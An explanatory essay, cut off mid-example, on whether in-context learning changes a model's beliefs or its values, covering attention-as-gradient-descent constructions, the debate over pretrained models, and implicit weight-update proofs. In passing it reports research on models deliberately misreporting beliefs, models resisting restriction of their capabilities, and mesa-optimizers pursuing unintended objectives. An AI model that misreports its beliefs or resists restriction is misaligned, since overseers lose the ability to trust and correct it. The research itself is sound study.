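# In-context learning as implicit optimization: does it update a model's values or only its beliefs?

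## What it means for beliefs or values to change while the weights stay fixed

In-context learning is a change in a language model's outputs that comes from the text in its input, with no change to the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. If a user types "Lisbon: Portugal, Nairobi: Kenya, Hanoi:", the model will most likely continue with "Vietnam". If the user types "Lisbon: Portuguese, Nairobi: Swahili, Hanoi:", the likely continuation is "Vietnamese". The weights are the same for both requests, and the earlier pairs determine what kind of answer follows "Hanoi".

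Researchers define in-context learning in slightly different ways. In the definitions given in *A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI Alignment Research*, a survey for people who work on AI safety, the weights stay fixed, but what counts as learning is open to dispute. Learning usually means getting better at a task, which is too narrow for a question about values, since an agent can come to want something different without getting better at anything.

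Text in the input plainly changes what a model treats as true. A model given an election result in its prompt can answer from it, even if training ended before the vote. It is much less clear whether text can change a model's values, where a value is something an agent wants for its own sake. We can leave open whether a language model wants things the way a person does. The narrower question is whether reading can change the part of the model's computation, if any, that represents options as better or worse and drives the choice between them. We call this part the evaluative computation. The world model is the part that represents how things are and what would follow from what.

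### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. Each layer in turn recomputes these vectors, and the intermediate results are called activations. The model uses the same weights to compute different activations for each input.

Each layer has two main parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. For the token at position $i$, with activation $h_i$, the layer multiplies $h_i$ by three weight matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value vector $v_i = W_V h_i$. It then compares the query with the key of every token up to that point, and the better the match, the more of that token's value vector it lets through:

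$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, the $a_{ij}$ are shares that sum to one, and $o_i$ is the output. In the example above, attention is how the tokens "Portuguese" and "Swahili" can affect what the model computes after "Hanoi". Despite their name, value vectors have nothing to do with values in the sense of wants.

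The second part is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)$ separately at each position, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Real models also run many attention computations in parallel and rescale the activations between steps. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a probability for each possible next token. This run from input text to prediction is called a forward pass. To write a whole answer, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass.

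The weights $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are frozen, meaning they stay the same while the model is in use. Earlier text can affect how the model processes a later token only through attention. So whatever a model learns from its context exists in its activations and is lost when the context is removed.

Two formulas recur in attempts to explain how this can amount to learning. Gradient descent is the usual method of training: it changes the weights $\theta$ in small steps, each in the direction that most quickly reduces an error $L$, with a step size $\eta$:

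$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a hypothesis $h$ deserves after some data $d$, starting from its probability beforehand and from how well it predicted the data:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\, P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Some researchers describe in-context learning as gradient descent that the forward pass carries out, and others describe it as Bayesian inference about which task or author produced the text. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses one notation for many methods of adaptation, in which a context $c$ yields adapted parameters $\theta(c)$ and the system predicts as if it had those parameters. The notation does not specify whether $\theta$ and $\theta(c)$ differ in the world model, in the evaluative computation, or in both.

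### A goal written in old terms

The worry that a new model of the world might unsettle an agent's goal predates large language models. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose goal refers to things in its ontology, the set of states and objects in its model of the world. In his example, the agent knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which a programmer has defined in terms of moving atoms. Someone then replaces the classical ontology with a quantum one, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. This causes an ontological crisis, in which the agent predicts the world better than before but cannot tell which states are good, because its goal uses terms that the new ontology doesn't contain.

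De Blanc proposed translating states of the new ontology into the old one rather than defining the goal over the agent's own sensory inputs. Sensory inputs survive any change of theory, but people who build an agent want it to change the outside world, and the agent may learn to manipulate a signal that stands in for that world. Suppose $U$ assigns a utility to each state of the old ontology $O_0$, and a map $\phi$ sends each state of the new ontology $O_1$ to a probability distribution over old states. The agent can then score a new state by translating it back and applying $U$. To find $\phi$, De Blanc searched for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. Translating a state, predicting the result of an action in the other model, and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting it in the original model. The two models should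 also predict nearly the same sensory data.

He tried this on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to be at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end to the same end and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells. The translated goal assigns 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell, which preserves the original goal.

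The corridor is an easy case, though, because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. Matching the two models' sensory predictions therefore helps considerably in finding the goal again. There is no equally convenient observation in the case of atoms and temperature, and de Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it required too much computation for large ontologies.

People have the same problem. *The pointer resolution problem*, an essay on pointing an AI system at the right target, gives the hypothetical example of an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. A modern listener may doubt that "soul" refers to anything. A plain yes or no can still help if the listener works out what the altruist was trying to learn.

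Many people who think about trained systems find it natural to reply to de Blanc that in his set-up a programmer writes the goal by hand and the ontology changes afterwards, whereas training shapes a network's world model and evaluative computation together. A training step that sharpens a concept can therefore also adjust whatever relies on that concept. By the time the system has a fine-grained picture of the world, its values have already been trained to work with that picture. Children seem to manage something similar, since a child who learns that people consist of cells still cares about people and keeps the old description alongside the new one.

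How reassuring this is depends on the training. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that a system's representations become only as precise as its learning objective requires, so the concept a goal needs may stay vague while others become more precise. It suggests building the intended target into the training signal at every step. With that condition, the reply looks fairly strong to me as an account of learned values, but it is still a claim about changes to weights.

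The reply is fairly strong where training meets that condition, but it depends on the weights being free to change. Suppose a trained model is working as an agent with the goal of funding research on a certain disease, and it reads in its context that the disease is really two unrelated diseases. No gradient step follows, so the weights behind its evaluative computation stay the same and only the activations that feed into them change. Training may have given the model a general ability to carry a goal over from old terms to new ones, or the evaluative computation may respond to the old terms but not to the new description.

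A commenter on *the pointer resolution problem* argued that language models are well placed here because they learn from human writing what people mean by their words, even when the words are confused. This is a good reason to expect a model to work out what the funder of the research would now want, but a weaker reason to expect the model to act on it.

### Four things that a context might change

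Take an agent that buys supplies for a factory. It has been ordering from supplier A. After reading a long file, it orders from supplier B. The file might have changed any of these:

1. **Beliefs about the world.** The file contains delivery records, and B turns out to be more reliable than the agent had assumed.
2. **Beliefs about what someone else wants, or which task is set.** The file contains an email in which the factory manager praises B's parts. The agent is still trying to serve the manager and has a new idea of how.
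3. **Instrumental preferences**, which are preferences for things that help to bring about something else. The agent now favours suppliers with a warehouse nearby, because it has read that short routes mean fewer delays.
4. **The evaluative computation itself.** The agent's beliefs about deliveries, about the manager and about consequences are what they were, and it ranks the outcomes differently anyway.

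Only the last is a change of values in the strict sense. The order form looks the same in all four cases.

An observer who sees only that an agent has switched suppliers cannot tell whether its beliefs or its utilities changed, because the choice depends on the product of the two. Suppose an on-time order is worth 5 to the agent if it comes from supplier A and 10 if it comes from supplier B, whose parts are better, and a late order is worth nothing. If the agent believes that A delivers on time with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3, A's expected utility is 0.8 × 5 = 4 and B's is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent orders from A. If B's probability rises to 0.5, B's expected utility rises to 5 and the agent switches. The agent also switches if the utility of an on-time order from B rises to 15 instead, because B's expected utility is then 0.3 × 15 = 4.5.

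Stating the probabilities in the question separates a change in beliefs from a change in values. After the agent has read the file, we can tell it that A will deliver on time with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3, and ask again. If it goes back to A, the file had changed its beliefs about deliveries. If it stays with B, B's parts must now be worth more than 13.3 to it, given that A's are still worth 5. Both conclusions assume that the agent accepts the stated probabilities. The test also doesn't show whose utility has risen, since the 15 might be the agent's estimate of what the manager would pay.

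Separating beliefs from utilities takes a lot of data in practice. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) studies a model of choice in which an agent usually picks the option with the higher expected utility. When the agent had to judge the probabilities itself, simulated choices gave a good estimate of how closely it followed expected utility, but poor estimates of its beliefs and utilities, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. Adding lotteries with stated probabilities makes the utilities recoverable in principle if the lotteries are varied enough. At a realistic number of choices, however, the lotteries reduced the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1%. Giving a model a few gambles before and after a context can therefore detect only a large change in its utilities, at best.

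Noise can also change an agent's choices. In Helzner's model, the odds of choosing A over B are $\exp(\alpha(4-3))$, where $\alpha$ measures how sensitive the agent is to differences in expected utility. With $\alpha = 1$ the agent picks A 73% of the time, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ only 52%. A long and confusing context could cause that drop without changing the agent's beliefs or utilities, but the added noise alone could not make the agent choose B more often than A.

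### How to tell them apart

The obvious test for a change in beliefs about the world is to ask the model for a probability before and after the context. The reported probability also has to account for what the model does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to check this without assuming anything about the agent's utilities. Models were asked for the probability that a condition is present and for a decision, in separate context windows. If the reported probability sums up what the model knows, the decision should carry no further information about whether the condition is present. As the probability rises, decisions should also shift towards actions that have higher utility when the condition is present.

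Yamin and colleagues ran four medical diagnosis tasks on GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All sixteen pairings of model and task failed the first check, but by very different amounts. Adding the model's decision to its reported probability cut the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama and about 5% for GPT-5 at high effort. On the second check, nine pairings moved clearly in the right direction and one moved clearly in the wrong one. Reported probabilities are therefore usable but imperfect evidence of belief in the stronger models. They also point out that a model that misreported on purpose could pass.

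Their framework suggests a further test for the purchasing agent. A belief should carry over between tasks with different stakes, so if the delivery records changed what the agent believes about B, the change should appear in every task where B's punctuality matters, including those where punctuality is undesirable.

*Right vs. Right* (2024) gave models dilemmas between two defensible values, then stated in the prompt which value should take priority. Models often dropped their original choice and complied. Among the top performers, the rate ranged from 71.0% for GPT-4o to 85.4% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. This doesn't establish that their values changed, just as ordering fish for a friend doesn't mean a person has stopped liking meat. To test this, researchers can keep the same context and ask the model to choose for a different person, or without serving anyone's stated preference. If the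 new preference disappears, it was a belief about what the first person wanted. If it persists, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have taken the earlier text as a hint about what any questioner would like to hear.

An instrumental preference should disappear when the model is told that the means no longer affects the end. If the purchasing agent is told that nearby warehouses make no difference to delays, it should stop preferring them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests instrumental preferences more formally, using twenty small scenarios that each have two starting states and two final states. One starting state might lead to the good final state 70% of the time and the other 20%. If a model prefers the first starting state only because of where it leads, rewards assigned to the final states alone should explain how it rates the starting states. *Utility Engineering* found that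 such rewards fitted the models' ratings increasingly well. To test the effect of context, one could swap the 70% and the 20% in the prompt and see whether the preference between the starting states also reverses.

Another way to cut the link is to tell models that a game is about to end, so that a threat to their later performance should no longer matter. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) did this. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded much as before, and the Claude models responded more strongly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their motive were instrumental. GPT-5's aversion to having its capabilities restricted was no longer statistically significant in the final round, which partly supports an instrumental motive. But the estimated effect only moved from −0.20 to −0.16, so this is weak evidence that anything changed.

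If a model is told that something no longer serves the purpose it was wanted for, and still prefers it, that preference may have become a value. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how people come to want for its own sake something they first wanted as a means, and warns that AI agents could do the same. The preference may also just be a habit, or the model may not have taken in what it was told.

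The remaining possibility is that the context changed the evaluative computation. Testing this partly means ruling out other explanations, by checking whether the new ranking survives when the probabilities are stated, the person whose wishes the context described is removed, and the links to further benefits are cut. The new ranking should also show up in what the model does, as well as in its choices between listed options. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, took preferences that models showed consistently in pairwise choices and looked for their influence on ordinary writing tasks such as essays, grant abstracts and translations. They concluded that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences have any incentive value for the model. A context that shifts only these choices may not have changed anything that drives behaviour elsewhere. Better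 evidence would come from finding the activations that track how good an option is and checking whether the context changes them while the representation of the facts stays the same.

The evaluative computation may not be a single mechanism, either. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that living organisms tell good from bad through many mechanisms, which evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, and that no single utility function can replace them. If a language model is similar, a context could make it rely more on one way of evaluating and less on another without altering either. The model would then pursue something different while that context lasted. Clearing the context would restore its old choices, but this would not show whether the context had changed its beliefs or its way of evaluating, because the weights stay fixed in both cases.

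## Constructions in which attention carries out gradient descent

Starting in 2022, several groups showed that attention can compute the steps of gradient descent on examples in the context while the weights stay frozen. Most of this work uses small transformers that predict numbers instead of words. Researchers can write down the whole learning procedure in these models, including the quantity it reduces, so the models are useful for studying exactly what gets learned.

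### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose a context contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model must predict the output for the input 3. The outputs are twice the inputs, so the right answer is 6. A simple learner assumes that $y = wx$, starts from $w = 0$ and reduces the squared error on the examples:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

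At $w = 0$ the gradient is (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the weight to 0 − 0.1 × (−10) = 1, and the learner predicts 3 for the input 3.

The learner can reach the same prediction without ever storing the new weight. Because $w$ starts at zero, the prediction for a query $x_q$ after one step is

$$\Big(\eta \sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\, x_q \;=\; \sum_i (\eta\, y_i)\,(x_i\, x_q)$$

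The left side computes a weight and applies it to the query. The right side compares the query with each example's input and adds up the examples' outputs, counting those with better matches more heavily. This is an attention computation, with the example inputs as keys and the scaled outputs as value vectors. The right side comes to 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3, as before.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, turned this rearrangement into a full set of weights for an attention layer, with inputs and outputs of any dimension. They made one change to the standard layer, which was to leave out the softmax, the exponential formula that turns matches into shares that sum to one. The result is called linear attention. Each token holds a whole example, $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$, and the weights are

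$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I$$

The keys and queries keep the input part of each token and drop the output part. The value vector of example $i$ is $(0,\; W_0 x_i - y_i)$, which is the error that the starting weight $W_0$ makes on that example. The matrix $P$ then multiplies everything by the learning rate. It also divides by the number of examples $N$, because their loss is an average, so a rate of 0.1 in the sums above corresponds to 0.2 in theirs. The layer adds the result to each token, which leaves the input part as it was and changes only the output part:

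$$y_j \;\leftarrow\; y_j + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i (W_0 x_i - y_i)\,(x_i \cdot x_j) \;=\; y_j - \Delta W x_j$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change that one gradient step would have made to the weight. The layer leaves all weights alone and subtracts from each output the part that the changed weight would have predicted. A second layer with the same weights can then work on what remains. The query token starts with an output of 0, and the model flips the sign of that entry at the end to read off its prediction:

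| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Query | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| After one layer | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3 |
| After two layers | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 |
| After three layers | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) | (3, −5.25) | 5.25 |

Ordinary gradient descent gives the same predictions. At $w = 1$ the gradient is −5, so the second step moves the weight to 1.5, which predicts 4.5. In this example each step halves the remaining error.

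If the layer had a softmax, the matches of 3 and 6 would become weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the layer would return a weighted average of the outputs 2 and 4, about 3.9. Whatever the matches, this average cannot exceed 4, so the layer could not return 6 unless something else rescaled the result. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax layer with one attention head could not match gradient descent. A second head can approximately cancel the offset that the softmax introduces, and their softmax models with two heads came closer, though not as close as the linear ones.

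### What training finds in small models

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. To test whether it would, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of regression problems, typically with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs. Each problem had its own randomly drawn rule, so the layer could not do well by memorising one.

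The trained layer reached the same error as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate, and its predictions changed with the query in almost exactly the same way. Two procedures can make the same predictions and still work differently, but the trained weights also matched the construction after a simple correction of scale, and averaging the two sets of weights left the error unchanged. The layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent when the inputs were much larger than in training, because a step size that suits small inputs overshoots on large ones.

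Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps so that progress is more even in all directions. Von Oswald and colleagues, who named the variant, had to fit an extra parameter to get this match, and ten parameters in all for a five-layer model.

Two further results brought the set-up closer to ordinary transformers. When inputs and outputs arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer model learned to copy each output next to its input in the first layer, which needed softmax, and then to take one gradient step in the second. When an MLP layer came before attention, the model could fit curves such as sine waves by running gradient descent on a linear rule over the features the MLP computed.

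The comparison with GD++ already suggests that deep models do something better than plain gradient descent. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, made that case for a twelve-layer softmax transformer. They retrained the final read-out for each layer in turn, which gave them twelve successive predictions, and compared these with the steps of known algorithms. The best match was Iterative Newton, a method that also uses the curvature of the error. In one dimension it improves an estimate $M$ of $1/S$, where $S = \sum_i x_i^2$, and sets the weight from that:

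$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k \sum_i x_i y_i$$

In the example, $S = 5$ and $\sum_i x_i y_i = 10$. Starting from $M_0 = 0.1$, Iterative Newton squares the relative error at each step, giving weights of 1, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Gradient descent halves the error at each step, giving 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875.

Between the third and ninth layers, each layer of the transformer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The gap between the transformer and gradient descent was clearest when the data varied ten times as much in some directions as in others. Gradient descent then needed around 2,000 steps, while the transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations. Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method, since other methods that use curvature showed a similar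 trend. They also mention a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Iterative Newton, which narrows the disagreement.

Whether attention carries out gradient descent, GD++ or Newton's method makes little difference to the question of values. All three reduce the same squared error on the context, but at different speeds.

### From regression problems to sequences

All these models had practised on regression problems laid out as examples and a query, whereas language models learn by predicting the next token. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, therefore trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence. A hidden rule turned each element $s_t$ into the next, with some noise, and every sequence had a new rule. The inner loss, the error that the procedure inside the forward pass reduces,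 was now

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\, \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

where $\Phi$ is the model's current estimate of the rule. A single linear attention layer again came to carry out one gradient step almost exactly. Standard transformers with softmax and MLP layers first joined neighbouring elements into pairs and then improved their predictions layer by layer. A seven-layer model performed almost like seven steps of an algorithm that the researchers had derived beforehand, with settings they had tuned for good performance and not for resemblance to the transformer. In these tasks most of the softmax layers behaved nearly linearly when the inputs had enough dimensions, so leaving out the softmax was less of a distortion than it looks.

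The evidence is weaker for the deep models than for a single layer. It rests mainly on matching error curves and on linear probes, which test whether a quantity can be read off the activations with a simple formula, but not whether the model uses that quantity.

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves a condition under which training produces attention that carries out gradient descent. The proof covers one linear attention layer trained on noiseless sequences $x_{t+1} = W x_t$, starting from weights that already have a convenient diagonal form. If the first element of each sequence has independent coordinates centred on zero, with finite moments, training converges to weights that implement one step of gradient descent on squared error.

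That step may still give poor predictions. If the first element comes from a normal distribution, the layer's prediction is on average one fifth of the true value, even with an unlimited context. This happens because the layer uses one step size for all sequences, while the right step for a coordinate of size $x$ is $1/x^2$. Squared error gives the most weight to mistakes on large coordinates, so the best single step size is much too small for typical sequences. With long sequences, it is the $a$ that minimises $E[x^2(1 - a x^2)^2]$, which is $E[x^4]/E[x^6]$. For a standard normal variable, this is 3/15, or one fifth.

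Zheng and colleagues also proved that when every sequence starts from the same vector of ones, the trained layer doesn't in general carry out plain gradient descent. Their simulations suggested a preconditioned version, which rescales some directions before taking the step. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews an earlier proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best possible weights for in-context regression give one preconditioned step. Training thus fits the inner procedure to the data the layer usually receives, a point that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, makes about in-context learning generally. It also says that the regression model deliberately removes the meaning of language. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) pointed out that much less is known about training with several layers.

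### The dispute over pretrained language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a much bolder claim. They argued that GPT models, trained on ordinary text, learn from examples in a prompt by implicitly fine-tuning themselves. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. If attention is linear, the examples in the context add this to the output for a query $q$:

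$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big) q = \Delta W\, q$$

Dai and colleagues interpreted $\Delta W$ as a gradient update that the forward pass produces.

The algebra is correct, but it holds for any value vectors. For $\Delta W$ to be a gradient step, the value vectors must be errors or play the same role for another loss. The von Oswald construction sets $W_V$ so that they are errors. The rearrangement does not show that the value vectors of a GPT model are errors too. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares Dai and colleagues' reading to calling a rock in a pipe a utility optimizer because it reduces the flow of water.

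Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned a model for one step per example, changing only the weights that produce key and value vectors. The resulting change in the model's attention outputs was closer in direction to the prompt's effect than a random change was. But a random change usually makes a model worse, while a good prompt and fine-tuning both improve it. According to the essay, two helpful changes may therefore resemble each other more than either resembles a random change, whatever the mechanism.

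In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) ran the same tests on an untrained model with random weights, which cannot learn in context. On a corrected version of the attention-output measure, the untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five datasets. On one set of film reviews, for example, it scored 0.18 and the trained model 0.17. A high score on this measure therefore can't be evidence of a learned ability. On the second measure, which compares where the model attends, the trained model scored much higher on one dataset (0.31 against 0.05) and about the same as the untrained model on some others.

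They also identified a structural problem. In a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, but in fine-tuning a layer's gradient also depends on later layers. A version of fine-tuning that updates each layer from its own prediction avoids this problem and raised the average attention-output score from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) raised several further objections in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* One is that the constructed key and query matrices are more than 99.99% zeros at the size of the language model LLaMA-7B, whose real matrices are far less sparse. This seems to me their weakest argument, because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and very different matrices can have the same product.

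Shen and colleagues' argument from order is better. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, while language models often answer differently when the order of the examples in a prompt changes. Deutch and colleagues replied that order does matter when gradient descent takes the examples one at a time. But Shen and colleagues had also tested such variants, on ten orderings of eight news items, and LLaMA-7B was still considerably more sensitive to order when it learned from the prompt than when it was trained with these variants.

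They also compared fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on a set of examples with putting the same examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning and prompting made different next tokens likely, and fine-tuning usually gave lower accuracy. On the news items, fine-tuning on eight examples gave an accuracy of 0.42, and it took 512 examples to reach 0.69. However, these runs went through the examples 200 times, while a forward pass would have room for a few steps at most. Fine-tuning only the matrix $W_V$ of one layer didn't match the effect of the prompt either, but there are far too many possible sets of weights to test them all.

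The capital-city prompts at the start of this article show another difficulty. "Lisbon: Portugal, Nairobi: Kenya" contains no information about Vietnam. The model already associates Hanoi with Vietnam, and the examples only indicate which of its many associations with Hanoi is wanted. The forum essay makes this argument with a similar prompt, and also raises the question of how a model could determine the loss from a natural-language prompt. One possible reply is that if training has arranged the vectors of cities and countries so that one simple map leads from each city to its country, a few examples might be enough to fit the map, which would then give "Vietnam" for Hanoi. That would be gradient descent on learned features, as in the sine-wave experiment, but most of the learning would have happened in training, before the model read the prompt.

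The single layer is linear in the query, but it builds the matrix it applies to the query from the examples, so the matrix is different for every context. Building this matrix is the part that deserves to be called learning. The essay is therefore too dismissive when it calls the single-layer result hardly surprising because one gradient step for a linear model is a linear operation, which a linear layer can express.

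Deutch and colleagues point out that the two sides often mean different things by gradient descent. In the regression work, gradient descent changes a small inner model that exists only in the activations, such as the single weight $w$. For Dai and colleagues, it changes the transformer itself. The objections are strong against Dai and colleagues' claim, but they leave open the possibility that some layers of pretrained models fit a small inner model to some kinds of prompt.

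These tests used models that are tiny by current standards, so they don't show how today's models learn from a prompt. Newer theoretical work has mostly extended the constructions. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), for instance, concerns classification and a form of gradient descent that compares examples using a similarity function. *Learning without training* (2025) derives an exact weight change for ordinary transformer blocks, and its result holds even if the inner procedure isn't gradient descent on a regression problem.

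### Two uses of the word "mesa-optimizer"

Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimizers, a term from Hubinger and colleagues (2019). Training is the base optimizer, which searches for weights that give a low training loss. If the resulting network itself searches for something that does well by some objective, it is a mesa-optimizer. AI safety researchers worry that the network's objective could differ from the one it was trained on, and that a capable agent might then act on the wrong objective.

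In the regression models, the search is over values of $w$ and the objective is a small error on the examples. Von Oswald and colleagues use the word "mesa-optimizer" to stress that training produced the search procedure without anyone building it in. This is a fair use of the definition, and they offer their models as a concrete toy case. But these models are very different from an agent with a goal. A spreadsheet that draws a trend line also minimises squared error, and it has no preference about the world. The attention layer doesn't choose between actions or consider their consequences. An agent that wanted its prediction errors to be small could try to make its surroundings more predictable, which the layer has no means of doing. The model takes one step per layer and starts again from the same $W_0$ in each new context.

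The inner objective can still be wrong for the task. The sequence models had learned to pair each element with the next. When the researchers gave them regression problems as a list, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, the models also paired $y_1$ with the unrelated $x_2$. The inner loss then included a useless pair for every useful one except the last, and predictions got worse for a while before they got better. This mismatch between what training instilled and what the new task needed led to bad predictions, but the models weren't working towards some other outcome in the world.

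### What the inner loss leaves out

In each of these constructions, the inner loss measures how far the inner model's predictions are from the data in the context and has no term for what would be good.

For the agent that buys supplies for a factory, the two examples could describe past deliveries. A route of length 1 led to a delay of 2 days, and a route of length 2 led to a delay of 4 days. After two steps of gradient descent, the fitted model predicts a delay of 4.5 days for a route of length 3. A buyer who wants the parts early and a saboteur who wants them late could both use this prediction, but they would choose different suppliers. The context has changed what each expects, and their aims play no part in the fitting.

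This is a good reason to read the update as a change in beliefs, and the sequence paper gives another. If the noise is Gaussian and the possible rules have a Gaussian prior, minimising squared error plus a penalty for large weights finds the most probable rule given the data. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the algorithm in their models in these terms. Finding the most probable rule behind some data is a very clear case of forming a belief.

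However, the data may be about what somebody wants. If the numbers stay the same but the inputs are the thicknesses of parts and the outputs are a factory manager's ratings of them, the layer does the same arithmetic and predicts that the manager would give a part of thickness 3 a rating of 4.5. The fitted weight then measures how much the manager likes thickness. It has the form of a utility function, even though the layer found it by reducing prediction error.

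Whether the agent's values have changed depends on what the rest of the network does with the predicted rating. If the agent already aims to please the manager, it has learned something about the manager and its values haven't changed. If the predicted ratings directly determine what it orders, and would do so no matter who had given the ratings, they function as an evaluative computation. The constructions only cover the prediction, so they can't distinguish these cases.

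A language model predicts text, and that text may also be an action. Suppose the context is a long record of a buyer who always takes the cheapest offer. The most accurate continuation is another cheap order. If software places whatever order the model writes, the system will buy cheaply and look as if it wants to save money.

The beliefs-only reading, on which the model has just formed a belief about the author of the record, is convincing if the model also has preferences of its own that it could act on when nobody asks it to continue the record. But a model that only predicts text may have no way of ranking options other than by the preferences it attributes to the author. A new belief about the author then changes everything that determines its choice between one order and another, and it is hard to say what else a change of values would consist of.

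The toy models were trained only to predict, so they are closest to this second kind of model. Developers also train today's assistants and agents with rewards for answers and completed tasks, which may give them ways of ranking options that don't depend on any author in the context. The squared-error constructions provide little evidence about how such a ranking would respond to new text, and they don't cover transformers that learn from rewards in the context itself.

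## The proof that a context acts like a change of weights

The constructions in which attention carries out gradient descent need particular weights and a particular kind of prompt. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google Research proved a result that needs neither. When a transformer block, meaning an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, runs with a context, its output is exactly what the same block would produce without the context if the MLP's weights were changed in a certain way. The model never makes this change, so the update is implicit. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the result is easy to overinterpret.

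### The formula

Let $x$ be the token at which the model makes its next prediction, which we call the query. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output when it receives the query alone, and $a_C$ its output when it receives the context $C$ as well. The MLP first multiplies this vector by a weight matrix $W$, and everything it does afterwards depends only on the product. A changed matrix $W + \Delta W$ therefore gives the same result from $a$ as the original matrix gives from $a_C$ if

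$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \Delta W\, a = W(a_C - a)$$

Many matrices satisfy this equation. Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries. The equation fixes the dot product of each row of $\Delta W$ with $a$, and the shortest vector that has a given dot product with $a$ points along $a$. If the required dot product for row $r$ is $\delta_r$, the row must be $\delta_r\, a^\top / \lVert a \rVert^2$. Stacking the rows gives

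$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

which works whenever $a$ is not zero. All the rows are multiples of one vector, so the matrix has rank one. It responds only to the part of its input that lies along $a$, and it always adds some multiple of $W(a_C - a)$. An input perpendicular to $a$ passes through as if nothing had changed.

For a single query, a rank-one change of weights can turn $Wa$ into any other vector, so the rank doesn't restrict what a context can do. A context is limited only by which vectors $a_C$ the frozen attention weights can produce from a piece of text.

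### A case to check by hand

Suppose $W$ is the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Without the context the attention output is $(1, 0)$, and with it the output is $(1, 1)$. The difference is $(0, 1)$ and the squared length of $a$ is 1, so

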